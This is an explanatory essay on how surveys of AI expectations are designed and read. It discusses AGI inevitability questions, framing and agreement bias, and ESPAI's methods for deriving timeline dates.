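# Surveying Professionals on AI: Inevitability and the Pace of Change

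## What surveys of AI expectations try to measure

Surveys of AI expectations are polls, forecasting panels and interview studies in which researchers ask people what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how soon, and with what consequences for work and the economy. Respondents include published machine-learning researchers, economists, business professionals and random samples of the public. The surveys often include pace questions, about how fast AI or its effects will advance, and inevitability questions, about whether a development will happen whatever people choose to do.

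Results from different surveys can seem to conflict when they measure different things. In G2's *Guardrailed Progress Is the Dominant Position* (2026), an interview study of 121 business professionals, 66% expected AI to bring gradual change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the average economist put a 61.4% probability on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The first result is about the pace of the change AI brings and the second is about the pace of AI progress, so they don't show that business professionals expect a slower transition than economists do.

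The two results are compatible. G2's interviewees described in their own words how AI would change work and society. The economists judged what AI systems would be able to do at the end of 2030, and were told to disregard whether anyone would be using the systems that way. The units also differ, since 66% is a share of people and 61.4% is an average of probabilities, most of it assigned to the moderate scenario. An economist who expects impressive AI systems by 2030 but slow change in most offices could have contributed to both results.

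### Who runs the main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

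The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The institute also worked with Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and several university economists on the study that produced the 61.4% figure (the "economic effects survey"). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the institute's plain-language summary of the paper, reports that 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

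Polling organisations such as the AP-NORC Center, Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac University survey samples of US adults, mostly about their attitudes to AI. Companies and campaigners run surveys too. The software marketplace G2, for example, interviewed people it chose for their direct experience of AI adoption, and its report also gives sales advice to software vendors.

### Capability and adoption

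Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is how widely people and organisations use AI. Karger and colleagues asked about both in the economic effects survey. For capability, they asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2030, a household robot would be on sale that could do at least four of five listed chores as well as a typical person. For adoption, they asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist at the beginning of 2030, and told respondents that an earlier study had estimated the figure for late 2024 at between 1.3% and 5.4%.

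The 61.4% figure concerns AI capability rather than adoption. Respondents read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, each describing what AI could do by the end of 2030. The instructions warned that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep capable systems out of use. A capability counted only if a system could do the task roughly as reliably as a 2025 professional, and for no more than that professional would earn in the same time. Without such conditions, each respondent would have to decide whether an impressive but prohibitively expensive demonstration counts. Capability can never be separated perfectly from adoption, though. If a robot has to be on sale to count, for example, the scenario already includes a small degree of adoption.

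Some of the economists explained in written comments, summarised by the Forecasting Research Institute, why rapid progress in AI might not bring rapid economic change. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which were in widespread use for decades before productivity visibly rose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work (AGI), puts "economic skeptics" in a separate category. Some of them expect the technology soon but economic transformation only in the 2040s or later. The review treats this as a separate dimension of disagreement, which seems right. People with this view couldn't express it accurately on a questionnaire that used a single scale from "slow" to "fast".

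### Speed and size

The size of a change is separate from its speed. To measure expected size, surveys have people compare AI with something familiar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report on the LEAP round of April and May 2026, used a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10.

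For a question about speed in the same round, respondents predicted the year in which an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their answers don't show how much they expected the world to have changed by then. A level on Silver's scale doesn't show the path either, since AI could reach level 8 by steady steps or by a jump in 2039.

Scenario labels blur the speed of change with its size. The economic effects survey labels its scenarios "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", but the text under each label describes how far AI has come by a fixed date. This design is sensible because fixing the date turns differences in speed into differences in level, which people can picture. However, respondents who skim the labels may be answering a different question from those who read the descriptions. G2's analysts classed all 121 interviewees as expecting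 AI to be transformative, so those who split between gradual and rapid change disagreed about its speed but agreed, at least on G2's loose definition, about its size.

### What people expect and what they want

Survey questions about the pace of AI can measure expectations ("In what year will AI be able to do most office work?") or preferences ("Should companies develop AI faster, more slowly, or at the present pace?"). Headlines often present answers to the second kind of question as if they were forecasts.

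The clearest recent case is the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), adds that 27% called the pace about right. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points, too small to put the majority in doubt.

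The 64% who answered "too fast" were comparing the speed they perceive with the speed they would like, so their answer doesn't show what they expect AI to do or by when. Someone who expects AI to outdo most workers by 2029 can answer "too fast", but so can someone who expects nothing of the kind this century and dislikes what chatbots are doing to schools. A third person may expect very rapid progress, welcome it, and answer "about right".

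Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the same poll said "too quickly", but this 22-point gap doesn't show that Democrats expect faster progress. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, had asked whether AI was moving faster than people had expected, and 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans said it was, a gap of only seven points. These are different polls, six months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the parties differ more over what they want than over what has surprised them. Quinnipiac's question is also limited, because "faster than expected" depends on an earlier expectation that nobody recorded. Across all adults, 51% chose that answer, which also doesn't show when they expect future advances.

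People surveyed about AI can expect one outcome and want another. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that a majority of US adults believed superhuman AI would be developed, while nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development. G2's interviews also covered both expectations and preferences. Of the professionals interviewed, 66% expected gradual change. On how fast adoption should go, 56% favoured moving forward with guardrails, 36% a slower pace and 8% a faster one. Readers who confuse the two sets of results will mistake preferences for predictions.

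### The world and one's own job

People also answer differently about the labour market than about themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 71% of adults said fewer. Quinnipiac asked a version with no time span, and 70% said fewer. When Quinnipiac asked people in work how concerned they were that AI might make their own job obsolete, only 30% were very or somewhat concerned.

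The same gap appears among white-collar employees, of whom 71% expected fewer job opportunities and 32% were concerned about their own jobs. Pessimism on both questions had grown since Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, when 56% of adults expected fewer opportunities and 21% of employed people were concerned about their own jobs.

Workers can consistently believe that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that their own job is safe, though some may be in denial. If AI removed one job in ten, most workers would be right on both counts. Losses may also fall on people whom employers never hire, and a sample of employed people leaves them out. The comparison is also flawed because respondents make a prediction in one question and rate their worry in the other. A person can think they are quite likely to lose their job but feel calm about it because they are close to retirement. A fairer test would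 use matching wording, such as the probability that the number of US jobs in an occupation will fall by 2030 and the probability that the respondent will lose a job to AI by the same date.

### Forms of answer and the numbers behind them

The simplest closed format is the agree-disagree scale, on which respondents mark how far they agree with a statement. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of US adults agreed that products and services using AI "make me nervous". Such questions are quick and work well for measuring feelings, but they work poorly for forecasts. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, and "strongly agree" may mean 70% certain to one respondent and 99% to another.

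Forecasting surveys therefore ask for a probability, from 0 to 100%, that a stated event will happen. Probabilities can be scored later. Of all the events to which a good forecaster gave 70%, about seven in ten should occur. But readers can misinterpret a probability if they don't read the event carefully. In a LEAP question on scenarios, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario as the best match for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected *Introducing LEAP* and the accompanying report after outside criticism.

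Researchers usually summarise answers with the median, the middle value when the answers are in order. Suppose nine people name the years 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2080 and 2300 for some milestone. The median is 2045, but the mean, or average, is 2074 because the one extreme answer, 2300, raises it. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, here 2035 to 2060, and measures how much the group disagrees.

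The same terms can describe the uncertainty inside a single forecast, and readers often confuse the two uses. In the spring 2026 round of LEAP, experts forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the labour cost. The typical expert saw a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The spread from 2039 to 2065 measures how unsure a typical expert is, not how far experts differ from one another.

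Those three points lie on a cumulative probability curve, a line that shows for each year the probability that the event has happened by then. It can only stay level or rise. This particular curve is also a conditional forecast, one that assumes a stated event occurs: the experts gave their dates on the assumption that a majority of the panel would agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists. They put the chance of that at 80%. Taking the condition away means multiplying each point by 0.8:

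- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The year in which AGI becomes more likely than not then moves from 2050 to the late 2050s. This sum is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on a condition that a headline leaves out.

A question's wording or format can shift any of these numbers even when its subject stays the same, which is called a framing effect. In February 2026, 63% of respondents in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) answered "too quickly", almost exactly AP-NORC's later figure, but only 19% answered "about the right pace", compared with AP-NORC's 27%. Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. Perhaps unsure people choose the middle answer when "not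 sure" isn't offered, or perhaps opinion changed between February and September. A split-sample test, in which randomly chosen halves of one sample get different wordings, would separate the two explanations.

In an open interview, respondents answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. G2's interviews with professionals took this form and lasted between 6 and 30 minutes. An interviewee can say that the technology will advance quickly while hospitals and schools lag, a view that many questionnaires don't offer as an option. The answers still have to be sorted into categories, but this happens later, and respondents don't see it. G2 used AI to analyse the transcripts and had its staff review them, so the analysts drew the line between "gradual" and "rapid".

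## Asking whether AI is inevitable

Inevitability questions rarely define "inevitable", and in ordinary speech the word can express at least four beliefs:

| Meaning of "it's inevitable" | Question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| It is very likely | How probable is it by a stated date? |
| No policy could stop it | How probable is it with and without a named policy? |
| I can't stop it, and nor can my employer | Would it still happen in your industry if your employer refused to take part? |
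| It is already under way | How much of it has happened so far? |

Suppose a manager at an insurance company is asked whether automated claims handling is inevitable. She thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will decide most routine claims by 2032. Her company already uses it for a tenth of them and couldn't resist the change for long while competitors cut their costs. But she also thinks that a law requiring a human signature on every decision would end the practice within a year. She could honestly answer yes, because the change is likely, has begun and is beyond her company's control, or no, because a government could stop it.

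A person can also hold one of these beliefs without another. An engineer might think AGI is unstoppable, because no government could suppress it once somebody knew how to build it, but also unlikely, because nobody will work out how this century. A change already under way may also stall, as when a company drops a chatbot after a year's trial. Whether a change has begun does have some bearing on how hard it is to stop. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that people have most freedom to choose when a technology first appears, before investment and habit fix the choice. Still, a respondent can accept that a change has begun without thinking it is too late to reverse.

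### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which a team at University College London (UCL) asked several thousand AI researchers about the inevitability of AI. The team collected 43,325 AI-related articles posted to a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, identified 165,226 authors, and emailed a random selection of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 71% had PhDs. They reported working in 92 countries, although the questionnaire was available only in English.

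Respondents marked how far they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". The results were:

- 51% agreed or strongly agreed
- 24% disagreed or strongly disagreed
- 25% chose "neither"

The questionnaire didn't define AGI, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn that the answers depend on what each respondent took it to mean. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gave readers a definition that respondents hadn't seen, which makes the result look more exact than it is. The article also noted that the question had no timeline and that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

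The 51% therefore records opinion in mid-2024. The nearest later figure is LEAP's 80% for AGI before 2100, from spring 2026. Belief in AGI may have grown between the two surveys, but these figures can't establish that because the respondents, the question and the unit all differ. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the 2024 survey, lists "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research" among its findings. This wording is strong, given that 49% of respondents did not endorse the statement it summarizes.

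The answers were related to other views. Across the whole sample, 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to favour speed, and more likely to see greater benefits than risks. They also differed in what they wrote when the team asked what one thing most worried them about AI:

| Main worry | AGI is inevitable | AGI is not inevitable |
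|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

Existential risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, and alignment means keeping AI systems consistent with human values and under human control. Expecting AGI goes with both enthusiasm for speed and fear of catastrophe, most likely because people who expect it take it seriously, and some of them are hopeful while others are frightened. The gap on hype mostly reflects the same belief, because anyone who doubts that AGI is coming will tend to think that others exaggerate.

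These comparisons need some caution because the team sorted the written worries into 51 categories and examined five background variables, so it could have run about 255 tests. Even if no real differences existed, around 13 of those would look significant by chance at its threshold of p < 0.05. The privacy gap is still clearly significant after allowing for that many tests (p = 0.00002), though it is also the hardest to explain. As O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge, tests of this kind can't establish causes. Belief in inevitability might make researchers favour speed, or favouring speed might make them more comfortable believing in inevitability.

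### What goes wrong in the wording

The tendency to agree with any statement is called agreement bias, and even a small amount of it matters when a result is close to half. If 10% of UCL's respondents would have agreed with anything, only 41 of the 51 percentage points represent real agreement. Among the other 90%, the share agreeing is then 41 ÷ 90, or about 46%, which is no longer a majority. Nobody knows how large the bias is in this sample, and researchers with doctorates may be less prone to it than most people.

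A split-sample test, in which some respondents see "AGI is inevitable" and the others see "AGI is not inevitable", can measure acquiescence bias. If 10% of respondents agree with anything, as in the invented example above, 51% would agree with the positive statement. Of those who saw the negative one, 41% would disagree and 34% would agree (24% who mean it and 10% who agree with anything). The gap between 51% and 41% is the size of the bias. O'Donovan and colleagues report only the positive wording. A simpler remedy is to replace the agree-disagree scale with a choice between two opposed statements of similar length.

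Double-barrelled wording combines two claims. "AI is inevitable and transformative", which resembles a category G2 used to sort its interviews, leaves no accurate answer for someone who thinks AI would transform society but that governments could still prevent it. The result is also ambiguous, because if 60% agree with the statement, at least 60% should believe each claim, but the true share for either could be anything up to 100%. Separate questions don't fully solve the problem unless the analyst also reports how the answers combine. If 80% call AI inevitable and 70% call it transformative, the share believing both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

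Many inevitability questions also don't specify a development or a date. "AI" already exists, so "AI is inevitable" could refer to chatbots in offices or to machines that outperform everyone. UCL's statement did specify AGI, but it gave no date, so it can never turn out false. A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2500 should both agree with it.

Adding a date helps, provided that the rest of the question is clear. In the fall of 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked 231 experts whether people would design AGI, test it and put it into wide use around the world by 2040. This is much better than asking whether AGI is "inevitable", but it combines capability with adoption. An expert who expected AGI in 2035 but slow uptake afterwards would have to give a low chance, as would an expert who expected no AGI at all. LEAP's definition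 of AGI avoids this problem because a system needs only to be on sale, not in wide use.

Even a question that names a well-defined development and a date is incomplete unless it also describes what people might do to prevent that development. To say that something will happen whatever people do, a respondent has to consider possible actions, such as halting the largest training runs or signing a treaty. If the question mentions none, one respondent will imagine a worldwide ban and another a voluntary code of conduct. Many will imagine no intervention at all, and their answers will be forecasts of business as usual.

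### Technological determinism and the rhetoric of inevitability

Scholars of technology debated inevitability long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of how writers on AI risk construct their scenarios, defines the strong form of technological determinism as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. Survey questions should treat these as two separate claims, because someone can believe that AGI is bound to arrive but that societies will decide how it affects them.

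A respondent can consider AGI inevitable without being a technological determinist, that is, without believing that technology develops by its own internal logic. They may instead think that companies and governments are competing so hard that none will hold back. An enforceable agreement might change that competition. UCL's item doesn't separate these two views, but a follow-up question asking for the respondent's main reason could.

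The critique credits determinism with drawing attention to hard constraints, such as limits on energy, that will apply to future AI whatever anyone wants, and with helping to chart probable paths of technical progress. Its main objection is that determinism neglects institutions and organised groups, and so misses points at which their decisions could change the outcome. Questions that mention no government, company or law have the same defect.

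Views about history matter too. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, contrast "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society, with a more mixed group of skeptics. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead predictions should extend, and how technology usually develops. They see these as mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change rather than about the technology itself. If they are right, two researchers with identical technical knowledge could answer UCL's question differently, and the results would reflect their reading of history as much as AI itself. That seems plausible for an undated question about an undefined technology, but less so for a question about one benchmark next year.

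Other scholars study what people gain by presenting AI as inevitable. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines a 2024 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which presents AI as the product of thousands of years of accumulating discovery. According to the paper, this makes AI look like the natural endpoint of human effort, which helps justify immense investment and lets supporters dismiss calls for caution as "anti-progress". *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that three groups who otherwise agree on little all treat the path of AI as largely fixed: some of those who fear extinction, who want centralised control; accelerationists, who reject regulation; and some critical scholars, who think reform is futile. The study argues that this shared assumption narrows the range of policies people consider.

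Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of whom represented the technology industry. She argues that the witnesses' accounts of AI made some forms of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. In her view, the pursuit of AGI results from choices by powerful people at a few companies. She draws on Winner's history of a mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed with public money. An estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared, and when farm workers' representatives sued, many people saw them as opponents of progress rather than as critics of the university's choice to fund the machine.

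This literature shows that talk of inevitability serves certain interests, but not that the talk is false, since an executive can profit from a correct prediction. Many survey respondents have often heard that AI is inevitable, and some will repeat the slogan when a questionnaire offers it to them. Analysts could use the coding scheme in *The Stories We Govern By* to check whether open answers present AI's development as inevitable or leave room for people to shape it, for example through leadership or regulation. They could apply the same scheme to interview transcripts, without the interviewer ever using the word "inevitable".

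### Forecasts that assume science continues

Whether a high-probability forecast is evidence of inevitability depends on what the forecasters had to assume. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". For shorter-term tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the work in under a year if it chose to, and the instructions added, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to."

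These instructions make sense for a study of technical progress, because they spare AI researchers from predicting wars and elections. But they also exclude the subject of an inevitability question, which is whether the technology can be stopped. Two researchers might both give the technology a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 if science continues undisturbed. One might think a strict international ban would reduce that chance to 10%, while the other thinks secret projects would keep it at 48% despite the ban. Their ESPAI answers would be identical even though they strongly disagree about whether the technology can be stopped.

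It isn't clear whether a ban counts as a "major negative disruption". A respondent who would welcome a treaty might not call it negative, and so might include the chance of one in the forecast, while another leaves it out. The instruction also came before the question on high-level machine intelligence but not before the parallel question on automating all occupations, so forecasts from the same survey may rest on different assumptions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of AI Impacts' later 2024 round. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, so the newer figures probably have the same limitation.

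Some ESPAI questions went further and asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Respondents can answer a conditional question without believing its assumption, but readers of the results can easily overlook that. Researchers who reject the assumption may also stay away, as Dietterich did.

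### The case against asking for predictions

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object to prediction surveys more generally. They argue that ESPAI treats AI researchers as though they had privileged access to the future, and that its "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing" reveals little about how diverse or uncertain their views are. They draw on earlier work in the sociology of technology, which found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. A headline such as "50% by 2047" can make thousands of hesitant guesses look like a scientific estimate.

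They also object that predictions make the future look settled. AI researchers help decide what AI becomes, but a forecasting question treats them as spectators. Karanam, the team member who coded most of the written answers, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers' views are valuable because they reveal the current concerns of people who steer the field, not because they predict the future. The team therefore relied partly on its open question about worries, which drew 3,718 answers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, which a survey asking just for probabilities of extinction could not have shown.

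In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replies that policy can't avoid guesses about the future. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, and she argues that it is better to know what thousands of informed people guess than to leave the guess unstated. She concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

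The charge that probabilities hide uncertainty is the weaker part of the UCL case, because a probability states uncertainty. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. A question that asked only whether AI would turn out well would not have shown this. UCL's own item hides more uncertainty, since "AGI is inevitable" is itself a prediction and an agree-disagree scale does not show how sure each researcher is. However, the team wanted to see how this attitude relates to others, and never offered the 51% as a forecast.

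The complaint about treating the future as given is harder to answer. A single probability, even one given honestly, doesn't show how much the outcome depends on what people do. But this is a reason to ask for more than one probability rather than to stop asking.

### A better question

A better question names a development, a date and a policy, and has respondents forecast with and without the policy. The version below borrows LEAP's definition of AGI:

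1. Suppose that no international limit on training AI systems takes effect before 2036. What is the probability that, by the end of 2035, a company will sell an AI system that meets the definition of AGI above?
2. Suppose instead that by the end of 2028 the United States, China and the European Union bring into force a treaty that bans training runs above a stated amount of computing power, with inspections of data centres. What is the probability now?
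3. What is the probability that such a treaty will be in force by the end of 2028?

Three invented respondents show what the answers can reveal:

| Respondent | Without the treaty | With the treaty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Ben | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Chloe | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

Ana and Ben might both agree that AGI is "inevitable", but Ben, unlike Ana, thinks the treaty would make almost no difference. Chloe also thinks it would make little difference, but she doubts that AGI will arrive by 2035 with or without it.

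We need the third question to calculate an ordinary forecast. If Ana thinks the treaty has a 10% chance of happening, her overall probability of AGI by 2035 is (0.9 × 80%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 75%. She can consistently believe that AGI is very likely and that governments could prevent it, because she doesn't expect them to act. A survey that recorded only the 75% would make her seem to believe AGI is inevitable.

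Analysts should calculate the difference for each respondent before averaging. If half of a sample answers 80% and 30% while the other half answers 80% both times, the averages are 80% and 55%. These averages look like a moderate effect that everyone accepts, but half the respondents gave a 50-point difference and the other half gave none.

The format has weaknesses of its own. People who see both questions together may give different answers because they think they are expected to. Giving each question to a random half of the sample avoids this but doesn't show how any one person's answers differ, so a large survey might use both methods. Respondents may also raise their probability because they assume governments would sign such a treaty only if AGI already looked close. The instructions should tell them to imagine the treaty starting from the world as it is today. A small difference between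 the answers shows only that people doubt this particular treaty. To find out whether they think no policy could work, the survey could add an open question about which measure, if any, would lower the probability most.

Asking about only one date can also make a delay look like prevention. Suppose Ana's answers for 2060 are 95% without the treaty and 90% with it. She believes the treaty would probably delay AGI past 2035 but barely change its chance of arriving by 2060. Asking about both dates would show this, but a yes-or-no question about whether AGI is "inevitable" would not.

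## Asking when a capability will arrive

Dates from surveys are some of the most quoted numbers about AI, and seemingly minor choices of method can move them by decades. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues got a date of 2047 when they asked AI researchers about machines that can do every task, and 2116 when they asked about every occupation.

AI Impacts has since run its 2024 round, but the 2023 round is still useful for understanding the method because Adamczewski has examined its analysis in detail and published his code. The opinions it recorded are now old, however. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first released the results in January 2024, and a journal published the final paper in October 2025, so a citation dated 2025 can refer to what researchers thought in October 2023.

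### From answers to a date

The method starts with a written milestone. Grace and colleagues used two versions of complete automation. One is high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. The other is full automation of labour, which means that unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and the instructions included "Think feasibility, not adoption." In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered about tasks and a separate random group of 774 answered about occupations. AI Impacts had tested the questions by having people talk aloud as they took the survey, to learn how they understood the wording.

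Respondents then gave their forecasts in one of two formats, again assigned at random:

- Fixed probabilities: in how many years will the chance be 10%, 50% and 90%?
- Fixed years: what is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? (For occupations, the last period was 50 years.)

Each person used the same format throughout the survey. In either format, they gave three points on a cumulative probability curve, and the analysts had to estimate the rest of the curve.

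For this, the analysts used the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero in the present and climb towards 100%. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. The analysts therefore chose the curve that came closest to each respondent's three answers. They then averaged the respondents' curves year by year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

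| ESPAI round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a "median estimate". That year is the midpoint of an averaged curve, but the median researcher may have given quite a different date.

Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, but forecasts for narrower milestones hardly changed. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. For the 32 that were identical in both rounds, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. This is partly because researchers already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had little room to move much earlier. Still, a large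 change in a distant date doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have changed their minds much about the next few years.

The date for occupations needs extra caution because it depends partly on extrapolation. In 2023, the year 2116 was 93 years away, but respondents in the fixed-years format gave no probabilities beyond 50 years. Their later probabilities came from a fitted gamma curve, which always approaches 100% eventually, even when the respondent thinks machines will never be able to do some jobs. Adamczewski tried several other families of curve and found that the combined result barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but a curve that could level off below 100% would be a harder test.

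### Every task or every occupation

In all three rounds, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation was more than sixty years later than the date for every task. Yet an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking more sceptical people about occupations.

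Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. If the two milestones are the same event, the gap is a framing effect. But respondents may not see them as the same, perhaps because a job like a surgeon's seems to involve responsibilities that no list of tasks captures. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Those asked about occupations first answered warm-up questions that the other group didn't get. They forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could replace, and forecast that too.

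The assumption about science looks too weak to explain the gap by itself. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the curve for occupations reached 20% in 2051, and by then the curve for tasks had passed 50%. Suppose the assumption were the only difference between the questions, and that a disruption would rule out automation by that date. Researchers would then have to think science more likely than not to be disrupted by 2051, with at most a 40% chance of escaping, since 40% × 50% = 20%. This calculation is rough because it treats the averages as if they belonged to one person, but it suggests that other explanations account for much of the gap.

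The warm-up questions seem a better explanation. Full automation can't come until the last occupation is automated, and respondents asked about it had just pictured that occupation. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones.

We can't tell from the ESPAI results which explanation is right, because the two groups' questions differed in all of these ways at once. A cleaner split-sample test would change one thing at a time. One random group could answer about occupations without the warm-up, another about occupations with the assumption about science added, and a third could name the hardest task they can think of before answering about all tasks. If the third group's date moved decades later, the warm-up would be the likely cause.

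Grace and colleagues also estimated the date another way, by asking researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If someone has worked in computer vision for 10 years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance in that time, the field would need another 20 years at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the question about occupations. This gives the earlier date some support, but each projection covers only one area of AI, and AI can reach human level in one area, such as translation, long before machines can do everything.

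### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The choice of format has a large effect as well. Adamczewski published the raw median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting:

| Format | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

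For tasks, the median researcher who named dates put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the median researcher who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 40 years away. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, averaged them, and got 17 years (2040) and 34 years (2057). The headline date of 2047 combines the two formats, so it does not show the 17-year difference between them. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

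The effect also appears for narrower milestones. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or sooner.

We can only guess why this happens. The years listed in a question may work as hints. A list that ends at 40 years suggests that the outcome could still be uncertain then, and respondents with no firm view may spread their answers across the range. In the other format, respondents have to name a year for 90%, even if they would never have called anything about AI 90% likely unprompted. A survey designer could test whether the listed years act as hints by giving one random group the periods 5, 10 and 20 years and another group 20, 50 and 100. If the implied dates differ, the list is influencing the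 answers.

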